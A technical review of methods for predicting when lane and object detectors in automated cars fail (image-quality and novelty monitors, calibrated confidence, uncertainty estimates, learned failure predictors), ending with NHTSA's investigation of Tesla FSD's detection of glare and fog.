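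### Does a bad image mean a missed line?

The case for input monitors has two premises:

1. Misdetections come from unfamiliar or degraded images.
2. The monitor recognises such images.
3. So the monitor catches misdetections.

The first premise is partly true. Kees and colleagues found that a pedestrian detector tended to miss more people in images with a low quality score. Panwar and colleagues found that the recall of an object detector trained on clear images fell from 0.56 in light fog to 0.25 in dense fog.

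But higher image quality doesn't always mean better detection. Panwar and colleagues compared three programs that remove fog from images, and the programs ranked differently on image quality than on detection results. A detector can also do well on unfamiliar images. Wu and colleagues trained CLRNet in clear weather, and it scored slightly better in fog. And a detector can miss lines in ordinary images, which monitors of this kind aren't meant to flag.

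The second premise has stronger support, at least for obvious degradation. *Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for farm machines that estimates how safely a camera can perform a given detection task, with a validation accuracy of about 90%. A later version, in *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025), classified images as safe or unsafe with 97.6% to 98.9% accuracy. The 1,592 test images included clear, dirty, foggy, raindrop-covered and overexposed images.

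These high accuracies are for judging the state of the image, and a detector can succeed on an "unsafe" image or fail on a "safe" one. In MIRMI's *ICRA 2025*, an interview published by a robotics institute in Munich, the team describes the difficulty of generating realistic low-quality images and of modelling how image quality affects a network's performance. Predicting misdetections from image quality depends on that second task.

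### An example with 1,000 frames

Suppose a car records 1,000 frames, and its lane detector misses a line in 34 of them. The figures are invented:

| Type of frame | Frames | Frames with a miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 880 | 9 | 1% |
| Rain, familiar from training | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 20 | 5 | 25% |

A perfect novelty detector flags the 20 unfamiliar frames, catching 5 of the 34 misses and raising 15 false alarms. A perfect rain detector flags the 100 rainy frames, catching 20 misses and raising 80 false alarms. Together they catch 25 misses with 95 false alarms, but don't catch the 9 misses in ordinary frames.

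Better recognition of novelty or rain can't improve these results, because both monitors already recognise their condition perfectly. If a condition makes up a share q of all frames and has a miss rate e, and the overall miss rate is ē, then for a perfect monitor of that condition:

share of misses caught = q × e / ē

share of alarms that are correct = e

For the novelty detector, the first formula gives 0.02 × 0.25 / 0.034, so it catches 15% of misses. The rain detector catches 59%. Although 80 of every 100 frames the rain detector flags are false alarms, it is still far better than chance, since 100 frames flagged at random would include only about 3 misses. Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the car responds. Giving more weight to earlier frames does little harm, but handing control to the driver each time would make the system almost unusable in rain.

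The same novelty detector can also perform very differently on another route. If the 1,000 frames consisted of 200 unfamiliar, 100 rainy and 700 ordinary ones, the same miss rates would produce about 77 misses. The detector would catch 50 of them, or 65%.

### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's wrong outputs it rejects. This treats the monitor as a failure predictor, a program that estimates whether the network is wrong. Most tests of out-of-distribution detectors instead measure how well the detectors separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

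To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They took image classifiers trained on three datasets of small images and mixed each dataset's test images with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed new kinds of object, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three were altered to fool the classifier. Doing this with two network designs gave 54 tests. The simulated detector used the true labels, so it rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one.

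Even with new kinds of object, which the classifier could never name correctly, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests. It missed a larger share with degraded or deliberately altered images, and it rejected many of these images that the classifier had identified correctly.

In driving, a novelty detector would probably miss more than 7% of the errors, because the share it catches depends on how many images are unfamiliar. If half of the images show new objects, and the classifier gets all of those and 7% of the familiar ones wrong, a perfect novelty detector catches 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.07), or 93%, of the errors. If only 2% show new objects, it catches 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.07), or 23%.

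Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether they were judged on catching errors or on recognising unfamiliar images, the usual test. Outside-the-Box, which checks whether a network's internal values stay within the ranges seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out on the usual test. A developer who relied on that test could therefore choose the wrong monitor. Fitting Outside-the-Box only to training images that the classifier got right raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

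The type of unfamiliarity still matters in testing. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a monitor against every likely threat, because it may catch errors caused by one and miss those caused by another.

Dario and colleagues applied the error-based standard to their runway network. They used 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were absent from training, and counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, misplaced it or reported a false one. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. They compared the image-quality monitor with one that checks the aircraft's position and angle against the design limits, and another that checks the network's internal values. The last column is calculated from their results:

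| Monitor | Wrong results rejected (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Position and angle | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

The image-quality monitor caught about a fifth of the errors but also rejected about a fifth of the images, so rejecting the same number at random would have worked almost as well. The monitor that used the model's internal values caught nearly as many errors with less than half as many false alarms.

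Dario and colleagues then added five kinds of corruption to the images, each at three levels. The results for the image-quality monitor include:

| Corruption | Images rejected | Error rate, all images | Error rate, rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mild | 40% | 24% | 22% |
| Fog, severe | 95% | 29% | 30% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 19% | 39% | 31% |
| Out-of-focus blur, medium | 100% | 42% | 42% |
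| Noise, severe | 100% | 82% | 82% |

The monitor recognised most of the corruptions, but within any one of them it could not tell the network's errors from its correct results. In severe fog it rejected almost everything, although the network was right on 71% of the images. Under severe noise, rejecting everything made sense because most of the network's results were wrong.

### Tests on driving images

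In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested the Mahalanobis distance with three networks that assign each pixel to a class, such as road or car. They trained the distance measure on the networks' outputs for Cityscapes, a collection of street images mainly from German cities. The method therefore doesn't rely on the image alone, but the study tests the same idea, that unusual cases are the ones a network gets wrong.

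The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct result, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 on new Cityscapes images, but only 0.54 to 0.73 on BDD100K, which has images from the United States and Israel.

The distance predicted errors less well on images unlike the training set, where the networks made more errors. For some networks and datasets, rejecting more of the distant pixels even raised the error rate among the remaining pixels. The cameras, viewing angles and labels also differed, so location alone may not explain why the distance predicted errors less well.

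Advani and colleagues tested their novelty score on a task closer to lane detection. They counted a frame as a failure if LaneSegNet's matched lanes were more than half a metre out of place on average. The AUROC was 0.636 with features from the whole image and 0.679 with features from the road area. It rose to 0.729 with features taken after the network had combined the camera images into a view from above.

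A program trained on examples of failures did better with the same road features, reaching 0.753. The features therefore contain information about errors that novelty alone doesn't capture. A program given only the lanes LaneSegNet reported reached 0.825. These figures don't cover missed or false lanes, because the measure includes only lanes the network found.

Novelty was almost useless for predicting failures in VAD, a network that plans the car's path. These failures were collisions and planned paths that differed from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average. The AUROC was 0.500 with front-camera features and 0.526 with bird's-eye-view features.

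### A small reflection on the line

Image-quality measures usually describe the whole image, but a lane line covers only a tiny part of it. In CLRNet's 256,000-pixel input, a reflection 12 pixels wide and 40 long covers 0.19% of the image. If the reflection brightens those pixels by 100 levels out of 255, the image's average brightness rises by only 0.19 levels. A passing cloud changes the average far more, so no sensible limit on average brightness would catch the reflection.

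*Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) tested how much the position of a disturbance matters. The study added artificial glare to the camera images given to AutoVLA, a model that plans a car's path. The glare was either over a road user ahead or at the same height elsewhere. Across 688 scenes, the planned path led to a collision in 16.1% without glare, 19.9% with glare over the road user and 15.7% with glare elsewhere. Both versions add similar glare, so a whole-image score would probably rate them about equally.

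The result doesn't hold for every model. For a second planner, Qwen-Drive, glare away from the road user raised the collision rate by 2.8 points, while stronger glare over the road user had no clear effect. Neither test involved lane lines, but a reflection over a line could hide it in the same way.

Measuring a strip around the expected line would make a small reflection more noticeable. In a strip 30 pixels wide and 200 long, the same reflection covers 8% of the pixels and raises average brightness by 8 levels. But the monitor needs an estimate of where the line should be. It could use the position from an earlier frame, though this becomes less reliable the longer the line has been missing.

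Local contrast can also be misleading. A bright reflection beside worn paint increases the contrast in the strip, so a simple measure would rate the view as better. To distinguish the reflection from paint, the monitor would have to analyze its shape and movement, which is much of what the lane detector already does.

The evidence for local measures is encouraging but indirect. Advani and colleagues' road-area score was somewhat better than their whole-image score, but they also modelled each camera separately, which may account for part of the gain. Kees and colleagues suggest that local quality may matter more than global quality for finding pedestrians, and plan to measure it around each detected object. That would help with uncertain detections but not with missed objects, which have no detection to measure around.

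Guo and Song built a local monitor that divides the image into blocks, each about one-fortieth of its width. The monitor compares each block with a clean frame from two seconds earlier and flags new overexposure or a large loss of texture. It flagged some part of most clean frames but did not flag rain, because the streaks leave local texture intact. It also discards flagged patches smaller than 1% of the image, which is 2,560 pixels in the CLRNet example, so it would probably discard the 480-pixel reflection. A lower limit might keep the reflection but would cause more false alarms.

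### Outside the design limits

Input monitors are easier to justify when the aim is to keep a system within the conditions it was designed for. The runway system is intended for clear daylight without fog or rain. Dario and colleagues consider it reasonable to reject foggy images even if the network would have been right, because such images should be rare in use.

Input monitors can also work when heavy corruption disrupts the network. Under severe noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The image-quality monitor rejected all of these, while the monitor of internal values rejected only a small share of them, equal to 4.7% of all images. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend using the image monitor first and the internal monitor on the images that remain. They still consider the loss of correct results too high for safety-critical use.

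For a car, the argument depends on the conditions its lane-keeping system is designed to handle. A system designed only for dry roads could switch off in any rain. If the system is designed to handle ordinary rain, switching off in all 100 rainy frames of the earlier example would discard 80 good results. The monitor would then need to separate light rain from a downpour, and it would still miss many errors in the rain it accepted.

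A system can respond to a warning by adjusting its detector instead of switching off. Kees and colleagues lowered the pedestrian detector's confidence threshold when image quality fell, so that it reported more low-confidence detections. Average recall per image rose from 0.428 to 0.474, while precision fell only from 0.996 to 0.984. However, they compared this with a fixed threshold of 0.7, and a lower fixed threshold would also have raised recall, so the gain doesn't show that the quality score was useful for deciding which images needed a lower threshold.

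Input monitors also handle lasting problems better than brief ones. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes a program that checks cameras for blockage, fogging, loss of focus, abnormal brightness and out-of-distribution frames. The program reports a change only when the problem persists, so the warning doesn't flicker on and off. This suits a fogged windscreen, but the program would give no warning of a reflection that hides a line for a few frames.

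## Predicting misdetections from the model's confidence

The detector's own confidence scores are an alternative to input monitors, and reading them takes no extra computation. To predict misdetections, the scores would have to be low for false lines and also give some sign that the detector has missed a line.

### What the score measures

A CLRNet score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that a candidate matches a labelled line, even though training sets a target of 1 for matched candidates and 0 for the rest. CLRNet uses focal loss, which gives less weight to candidates that the network already scores well. In its simplest form, the loss for a candidate with target 1 and score p is −(1 − p)² log p. For a group of candidates of which 80% have target 1, the average loss is lowest at a score of about 0.63, so even a network that learned its task perfectly would output scores that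 are not probabilities.

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies:

P(line is right | score = s) = s

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, describe the usual measure, the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by score and compares each bin's average score, conf, with the share of its predictions that are right, acc:

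ECE = Σ (n / N) × |conf − acc|

Here n is the number of predictions in a bin and N is the total. Suppose a detector reports 100 lines with a score of 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 with a score of 0.6, of which 70 are right. In each bin, the score differs from the share of correct lines by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1, although across all 200 lines the average score and the share of correct lines are both 0.75. The detector is over-confident about the first group and under-confident about the second. Ao and colleagues found that many recent image classifiers are under-confident, and that common corrections, designed for over-confidence, can make the under-confidence worse.

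*Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues, 2022) found that object detectors are miscalibrated too. For lane lines, calibration also depends on how much a predicted line must overlap the true one to count as correct. Precision falls as the required overlap rises, but the confidence scores stay the same, so they can be calibrated for at most one overlap threshold.

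Calibrated scores make it easier to choose a threshold. Suppose missing a line is λ times as bad as reporting a false one. Keeping a candidate with probability p costs 1 − p on average, and dropping it costs λp, so the detector should keep it if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If a miss is three times as bad as a false detection, the threshold for accepting a detection is a probability of 0.25. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies this rule to an object detector, using a second model to turn the detector's outputs into calibrated probabilities. On new images from the collection used to fit the second model, the calibration error was 0.11 percentage points. In fog images from another collection, 17% of the boxes given a probability of about 9.1% were real objects, so the probabilities were too low in fog, though the change of collection may have contributed.

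### Calibrated scores can still rank badly

If a detector gives every line a score of 0.8 and 80% of its lines are right, its scores are perfectly calibrated but can't identify the wrong lines, because every line has the same score. A failure predictor has to rank wrong lines below right ones, and AUROC measures how well it does this.

Scores can also rank well and be badly calibrated. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the network's raw output z by a constant T before converting it to a score:

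score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

With T = 1, raw outputs of 2 and 1 become scores of 0.88 and 0.73. With T = 2, they become 0.73 and 0.62. The second pair may fit the observed frequencies better, but the order, and therefore the AUROC, is the same. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about failure prediction in general.

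Ao and colleagues cite earlier research that found that most calibration methods worsen failure detection, because these methods bring the scores of right and wrong predictions closer together. Ao and colleagues argue that a suitable method can help, and propose a separate temperature for each class. Separate temperatures can change the ranking between classes, but a lane detector with one score per line has no classes to adjust.

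### Tying the score to the line's position

CLRerNet, the detector that Honda and Uchida built on CLRNet, improves the ranking by changing which candidates get a target of 1. CLRNet measures the overlap between a candidate and a labelled line row by row, giving both the same horizontal width everywhere. This makes a slanted line thinner than the 30-pixel strip in the benchmark. CLRerNet multiplies the width by

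√(Δx² + Δy²) / Δy

where Δx and Δy are the sideways and vertical changes along a short piece of the line. For a line at 30 degrees to the horizontal, this factor is 2. Two such lines, parallel and 20 pixels apart horizontally, overlap by (30 − 20) / (30 + 20), or 0.2, with the fixed width. With the corrected width, the overlap is (60 − 20) / (60 + 20), or 0.5, the same as in the benchmark.

CLRerNet uses this overlap to decide how many and which candidates to assign to each line, and to correct their positions. The targets are still 1 and 0, so the score follows the overlap only indirectly. Even so, the average difference between score and overlap shrank for slanted lines.

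The effect on detection was small. F1 on CULane rose from 80.86 to 81.12, averaged over five training runs, and to 81.43 with longer training. In the five-run averages, F1 rose from 81.94 to 83.71 in shadow, hardly changed at night, and fell from 75.23 to 74.41 in dazzling light. These results are far below the 98.47 that Honda and Uchida obtained with ideal scores. They attribute part of the gap to inconsistent labels and unbalanced training data.

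### A missed line has no score

Even perfect confidence scores for the reported lines would not directly warn of a missed line. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* notes the same problem with vehicles, since a calibrated score describes the reliability of a reported box and a missed vehicle has no box. An empty output may also be correct, because some roads have no lines.

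CLRNet also scores the candidates it rejects, and these scores may help predict missed lines. With a threshold of 0.39, an empty output is more suspicious if its best candidate scored 0.35 than if it scored 0.02. A monitor would first have to remove duplicates and candidates close to a reported line. If the remaining scores were calibrated, their sum would estimate the number of missed lines. For example, rejected candidates in three different places, with scores of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, would give an estimate of 0.6 missed lines.

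Taylor and colleagues' results for objects show how many false alarms can accompany this evidence. They chose a separate threshold for each weather condition and time of day, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects. These thresholds produced 1.6 to 117 false alarms per image, depending on the condition, with the highest numbers at night. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even when the detector kept every box with a score above 0.001, so no threshold could have recovered them.

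Low scores may be more useful for lanes, since a road has few lines and CLRNet's candidates cover the whole image. But Honda and Uchida's test used ideal scores, so it doesn't show that the right candidate's real score can be told apart from the scores of candidates on bare asphalt.

Scores from consecutive frames could also help predict misses. If a line's score falls from 0.60 to 0.52 and then 0.43, the model may soon miss the line. The score would not decline beforehand if a wiper blade covered the line from one frame to the next.

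### LanePerf: estimating the score of a stretch of road

Wu and colleagues tested how well a detector's outputs predict its F1 when nobody has labelled the images. They used the three CLRNet versions described earlier, each trained on a single condition. For each OpenLane segment of about 200 frames, six methods estimated F1:

- Average confidence is the mean score of all reported lines.
- Difference of confidence adds a constant to that mean, equal to the gap between actual F1 and average confidence on validation images from the training condition.
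- Average thresholded confidence is the share of reported lines that score above a second threshold. Wu and colleagues chose this threshold so that the share matched F1 on validation segments.
- Feature distance compares the mean and spread of the reported lines' features with those from training. A straight-line formula converts the distance into an F1 estimate.
- The energy method does the same with a quantity calculated from the network's raw outputs for "line" and "no line".
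- LanePerf is a small network that receives the features of the reported lines, plus image features from CLIP, a general-purpose image network. It learns to predict F1 from labelled validation segments.

Wu and colleagues measured the average absolute error of the estimates and Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

N is the number of segments, and d is the difference between a segment's predicted and actual rank. If a method orders five segments correctly except for swapping two neighbours, ρ is 0.9. A value of 0 means no relation between the predicted and actual ranks.

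| Method | Error, all conditions | Rank correlation, all conditions | Error, rain | Rank correlation, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanePerf | 0.117 | 0.727 | 0.117 | 0.740 |
| Average confidence | 0.130 | 0.669 | 0.135 | 0.642 |
| Feature distance | 0.168 | 0.628 | 0.180 | 0.605 |
| Difference of confidence | 0.176 | 0.669 | 0.171 | 0.642 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.183 | 0.635 | 0.241 | 0.385 |
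| Energy | 0.213 | 0.559 | 0.180 | 0.446 |

Average confidence, the simplest method, came second. Adding a constant to it cannot change the ranking, but it increased the error from 0.130 to 0.176 because the constant, fitted to the training condition, was wrong for the new ones. Average thresholded confidence also relies on a number fitted to familiar images, and its rank correlation fell to 0.385 in rain. Wu and colleagues conclude that such corrections fit the training condition too closely.

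LanePerf's overall error was 10% lower than that of average confidence, but average confidence had the smaller error on highways (0.074 against 0.103) and at night (0.098 against 0.113). LanePerf's error of 0.117 is also large compared with the effects it should detect, since CLRNet's F1 was only 0.14 lower in rain than in clear weather.

LanePerf can also handle an empty output. Wu and colleagues shortened the segments to 50 frames so that more of them would contain no lines. In one segment, the car was turning and CLRNet correctly reported no lines. The average-confidence method had no scores to average, so it defaulted to an F1 estimate of 0. LanePerf used the image features and came closer to the actual F1.

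Image features alone were not enough, however. LanePerf without the lane features did worse than the full version, the version with only lane features, and average confidence. This agrees with the weak results of input monitors.

LanePerf predicts the F1 of a whole segment rather than the next miss. A 200-frame segment lasts almost seven seconds at 30 frames a second, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 185 metres in that time. An F1 estimate of 0.6 for the segment doesn't identify which frames or lines went wrong. A method could also rank segments fairly well just by distinguishing simple roads from complicated ones. LanePerf is therefore better suited to choosing recordings for people to label than to warning a driver.

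The tests also excluded the target conditions from the training of both CLRNet and LanePerf, so the results for rain don't show how well the methods would predict errors in rain that the detector had trained on.

### Estimating how far a line may be out of place

Some detectors attach an uncertainty to each part of a line. Efrat, Bluvstein and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Local 3D Lane Detection and Uncertainty Estimation*, divide the road, seen from above, into tiles of 1.28 by 3 metres. For each tile that a line crosses, the network predicts the line's sideways offset, angle and height, and a variance σ² for each. It learns the variance by minimising

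½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the true value and μ the predicted one. If the error is 20 centimetres, this expression is lowest when σ is also 20 centimetres. A smaller σ makes the second term grow, and a larger one makes the first term grow.

Efrat and colleagues then rescaled the variances on 5,000 separate images and tested them on 1,000 images of a rural area. They grouped the detected lane points by predicted uncertainty and compared each group's prediction with its actual error. The two differed by 11% on average. In a simpler version that learned only from errors within a single tile, the difference was 60%, because a tile's size limits how large those errors can be.

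This is good evidence for calibration, especially since most of the training images showed highways. But it concerns averages over groups of points, and the uncertainty is little help in detecting missed lines, because a missed line has no predicted point and therefore no variance. The variance of a false line can't be checked either, since there is no true position to compare it with. Efrat and colleagues show larger uncertainties at sharp curves, at long distances and behind obstacles, but do not test bad weather separately.

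Later work extends the idea. Liu and Yuan (2025), in *Monocular 3D Lane Detection via Structure Uncertainty-Aware Network with Curve-Point Queries*, predict separate sideways and vertical uncertainties for each short piece of line so that the network can allow for noisy labels, which they say are common in extreme light and weather. *Learning Lane-Structured Conditioning Fields for Online HD Mapping* (2026) uses predicted variance to steer a lane-mapping network away from unreliable parts of the scene. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) estimates uncertainty about both the position and the type of lines in a map, and illustrates it with a junction partly hidden by trees. Example scenes can show that an uncertainty estimate is plausible, but not how often it is high when the predicted line is wrong.

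Song, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Camera Agnostic Two-Head Network for Ego-Lane Inference*, deal with a related task, finding which lane the car is in. Their network counts lanes from the left edge of the road and from the right, and collects evidence for each of three possible answers per side. The uncertainty is

u = 3 / (3 + total evidence)

The uncertainty u falls from 1 with no evidence to 0.1 when the evidence totals 27. The program uses the count from the side with the lower uncertainty. This method requires only one run of the network, but it estimates which lane the car is in, not whether a particular line is missing.

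### Comparing several answers

Another approach is to run several networks, or variations of one network, and measure how much their outputs differ. A deep ensemble uses separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off. If only two of five networks find a line, that disagreement can reveal a missed line even when the network that controls the car detects nothing.

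The main drawback is the amount of computation. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that dropout usually takes 10 to 50 runs per image and describes this as infeasible for time-critical systems. Honda and Uchida measured 185 frames a second for CLRNet on a powerful desktop graphics card. Running the whole network 10 times per image would reduce this to 18.5 frames a second, and running it 50 times would reduce it to 3.7. Wu and colleagues left out methods that compare several networks for the same reason, so their results don't show how well disagreement predicts lane misdetections.

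*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested both techniques in a simulator, on self-driving networks rather than lane detectors. It set an alarm threshold based on normal driving and checked whether uncertainty rose above it shortly before a failure.

Corbière and colleagues compared dropout with ordinary confidence scores on image classification and on labelling the pixels of road scenes. On the road scenes, the AUROC for finding mislabelled pixels was 0.844 with ordinary scores and 0.846 with dropout, a negligible gain for much more computation. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which depends only on how evenly the probability is spread. Entropy is therefore the same whether the model gives 0.65 to the right class and 0.35 to the wrong one or the reverse, although only the first prediction is correct.

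### Training a program to predict failures

Corbière and colleagues' method trains a second network to estimate, from the first network's features, the probability that the first network gave to the true class. This probability has to be estimated because the true class is unknown in use. With two classes, such as "line" and "no line", the first network's answer was right only if the probability is above 0.5. On the road scenes, the method's AUROC was 0.850, only slightly better than 0.844 for the ordinary scores. A well-trained network makes few errors on its training images, so the second network has few examples of failure to learn from.

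Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, address missed objects directly. Their program predicts whether an object detector has missed any person in an image:

1. Run the detector on labelled images, and mark an image as unsafe if the detector misses at least one person.
2. Take the detector's internal features, and the features that DINO, a general-purpose image network, calculates from the same image.
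3. Train a program to convert both into lists of 64 numbers that are similar for safe images and dissimilar for unsafe ones.
4. Reject new images whose two lists are too dissimilar.

On familiar kinds of image, the AUROC for finding unsafe images was 0.929. Three novelty detectors scored 0.525 to 0.543, barely better than chance, because most misses occurred in ordinary images. With a threshold set to reject about 5% of the safe images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images.

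The gain was smaller in bad weather. On a separate set of images with rain, snow or fog, recall rose from 66.1% when accepting every image to 71.4%, compared with 68.3% for the best novelty detector. A program trained on the same safe and unsafe labels, but only with DINO's features, reached 65.2%, slightly below the starting figure. As with LanePerf, general image features were useful only when combined with the detector's own features.

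The results for familiar images may look better than they are, because an image with more people is more likely to contain a missed one. If a detector finds each person with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it finds everyone in 80% of images with one person but in only 17% of images with eight. A program could therefore achieve much of the reported gain by rejecting images that show many people. Rejecting an image also doesn't detect the people the detector missed.

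The same method could be applied to lanes by marking a frame unsafe if the detector misses a line of the car's own lane. An image contains only a few lane lines, so counting them would be less of a shortcut. In the closest test on lanes, by Advani and colleagues, a program trained on failures predicted misplaced lines but not missed ones.

### When a network is confidently wrong

These signals differ in the kind of uncertainty they can register:

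| Signal | Uncertainty it can register | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Mainly aleatoric | Lanes, objects, road scenes |
| Predicted position variance | Aleatoric | Lanes |
| Dropout or several networks | Epistemic | Road scenes, simulated driving |
| Predictor trained on failures | Both, if similar failures were in its training | People, road scenes, lane positions |

The division follows *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) for the first signal and *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* for the next two. It is not strict, because a detector that has never seen a wet road at night may give a lamp's reflection a high score and a small position variance.

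Honda and Uchida show such an error on a CULane image, where CLRNet gave a high score to a line that missed the labelled one and a low score to another candidate in the right place. In a night scene from *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, a detector placed a box accurately around a train but labelled it a bus, with a score of 0.999. Both errors would pass a threshold on the score.

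Comparing several networks can reveal such an error only if their outputs differ. If all of them learned from the same images that long bright strips are lane lines, they may all mistake the reflection for a lane line. Networks trained on different images are less likely to make the same mistake, which is one reason to compare a detector with a general-purpose network such as DINO.

Some confident errors don't indicate a fault in the network. Of 1,000 lines that a calibrated detector scores at 0.98, about 20 are wrong. If fog has completely hidden a line, a low score is the correct response to the image. A second network given the same frame has no more evidence than the first.

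## Whether cars notice that their cameras are impaired

When glare hides a lane line completely, no detector can find it in that frame. The car can still detect that its view is poor and prompt the driver to take over. US investigators are examining whether Tesla's cars, whose driver-assistance system relies on cameras alone, do this in time.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) controls the car's steering and speed while the driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely only on cameras. It then added a degradation detection system. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* (2026), this system is meant to recognise impaired visibility and warn the driver to take control.

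The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury.

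On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the case had grown to nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

NHTSA also changed the allegation. In 2024 it was asking whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. Its closing report on the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. A system that can't drive in fog could still pass this second test by warning the driver early enough.

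In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These failures involve a whole driving system, FSD, which plans its path from vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signals and the road itself. NHTSA doesn't mention a missed lane line in its reports. The failures are still relevant to lane detection because the same glare can hide a line, and the driver would need the same warning.

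Tesla began to develop an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In its report on the start of the second stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA raises concerns about both the original system and the updated one. At that point the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

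Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked for a technical description. If the technique uses raw sensor values that ordinary image processing would compress or discard, it could recover some faint contrast, but not from saturated pixels.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asked Tesla for detailed answers by 12 August. For each kind of poor visibility, the agency wants to know how much time passes:

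- between the moment the fog or glare comes into view and the moment FSD recognises it;
- between recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
- between first detection and the alert to the driver;
- between the alert and disengagement.

NHTSA also asks which conditions FSD cannot recognise at all. It asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not describe the document's contents.

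In early December 2026 the engineering analysis was still open. NHTSA had not announced a recall, and no answer from Tesla had become public.

### What the crash record leaves open

Nine crashes don't show how often the warnings fail. If FSD warns a driver who then takes over safely, there is no crash to report, so the record leaves out almost all successful warnings. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many times the cars encountered conditions such as blinding glare. NHTSA has asked for counts of correct alerts, false alerts and missed conditions, which would help to estimate that rate.

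The true number of crashes may also be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has since requested Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow it to calculate a crash rate per mile of FSD use, but not per mile in fog or glare.

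The record also does not show that earlier alerts would have prevented the crashes. A driver who looks up in time may face the same low sun as the camera. Neither of the 2026 reports compares FSD with unassisted drivers in similar visibility, so they do not show whether FSD made matters worse.

Tesla's training data is not public, so nobody outside the company can say whether glare, fog and dust were in-distribution for FSD. In its letter, NHTSA asks how many examples of each condition were in the training, validition and test data for two programs, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. Both are part of the degradation detection system, so even a complete answer might not show what the networks that find vehicles and lane lines were trained on.

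The investigation largely excludes ordinary rain and darkness. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and a footnote explains that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may clear darkness. This is too optimistic for lane lines, because the cars in AAA's spray test often crossed a marking even though the wipers ran throughout. Wipers also don't remove water from the road.

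### How ISO 21448 describes a missed line in glare

A car can fail in glare even when every part works as designed. The international standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because the design or its performance isn't good enough for the situation, a subject called "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

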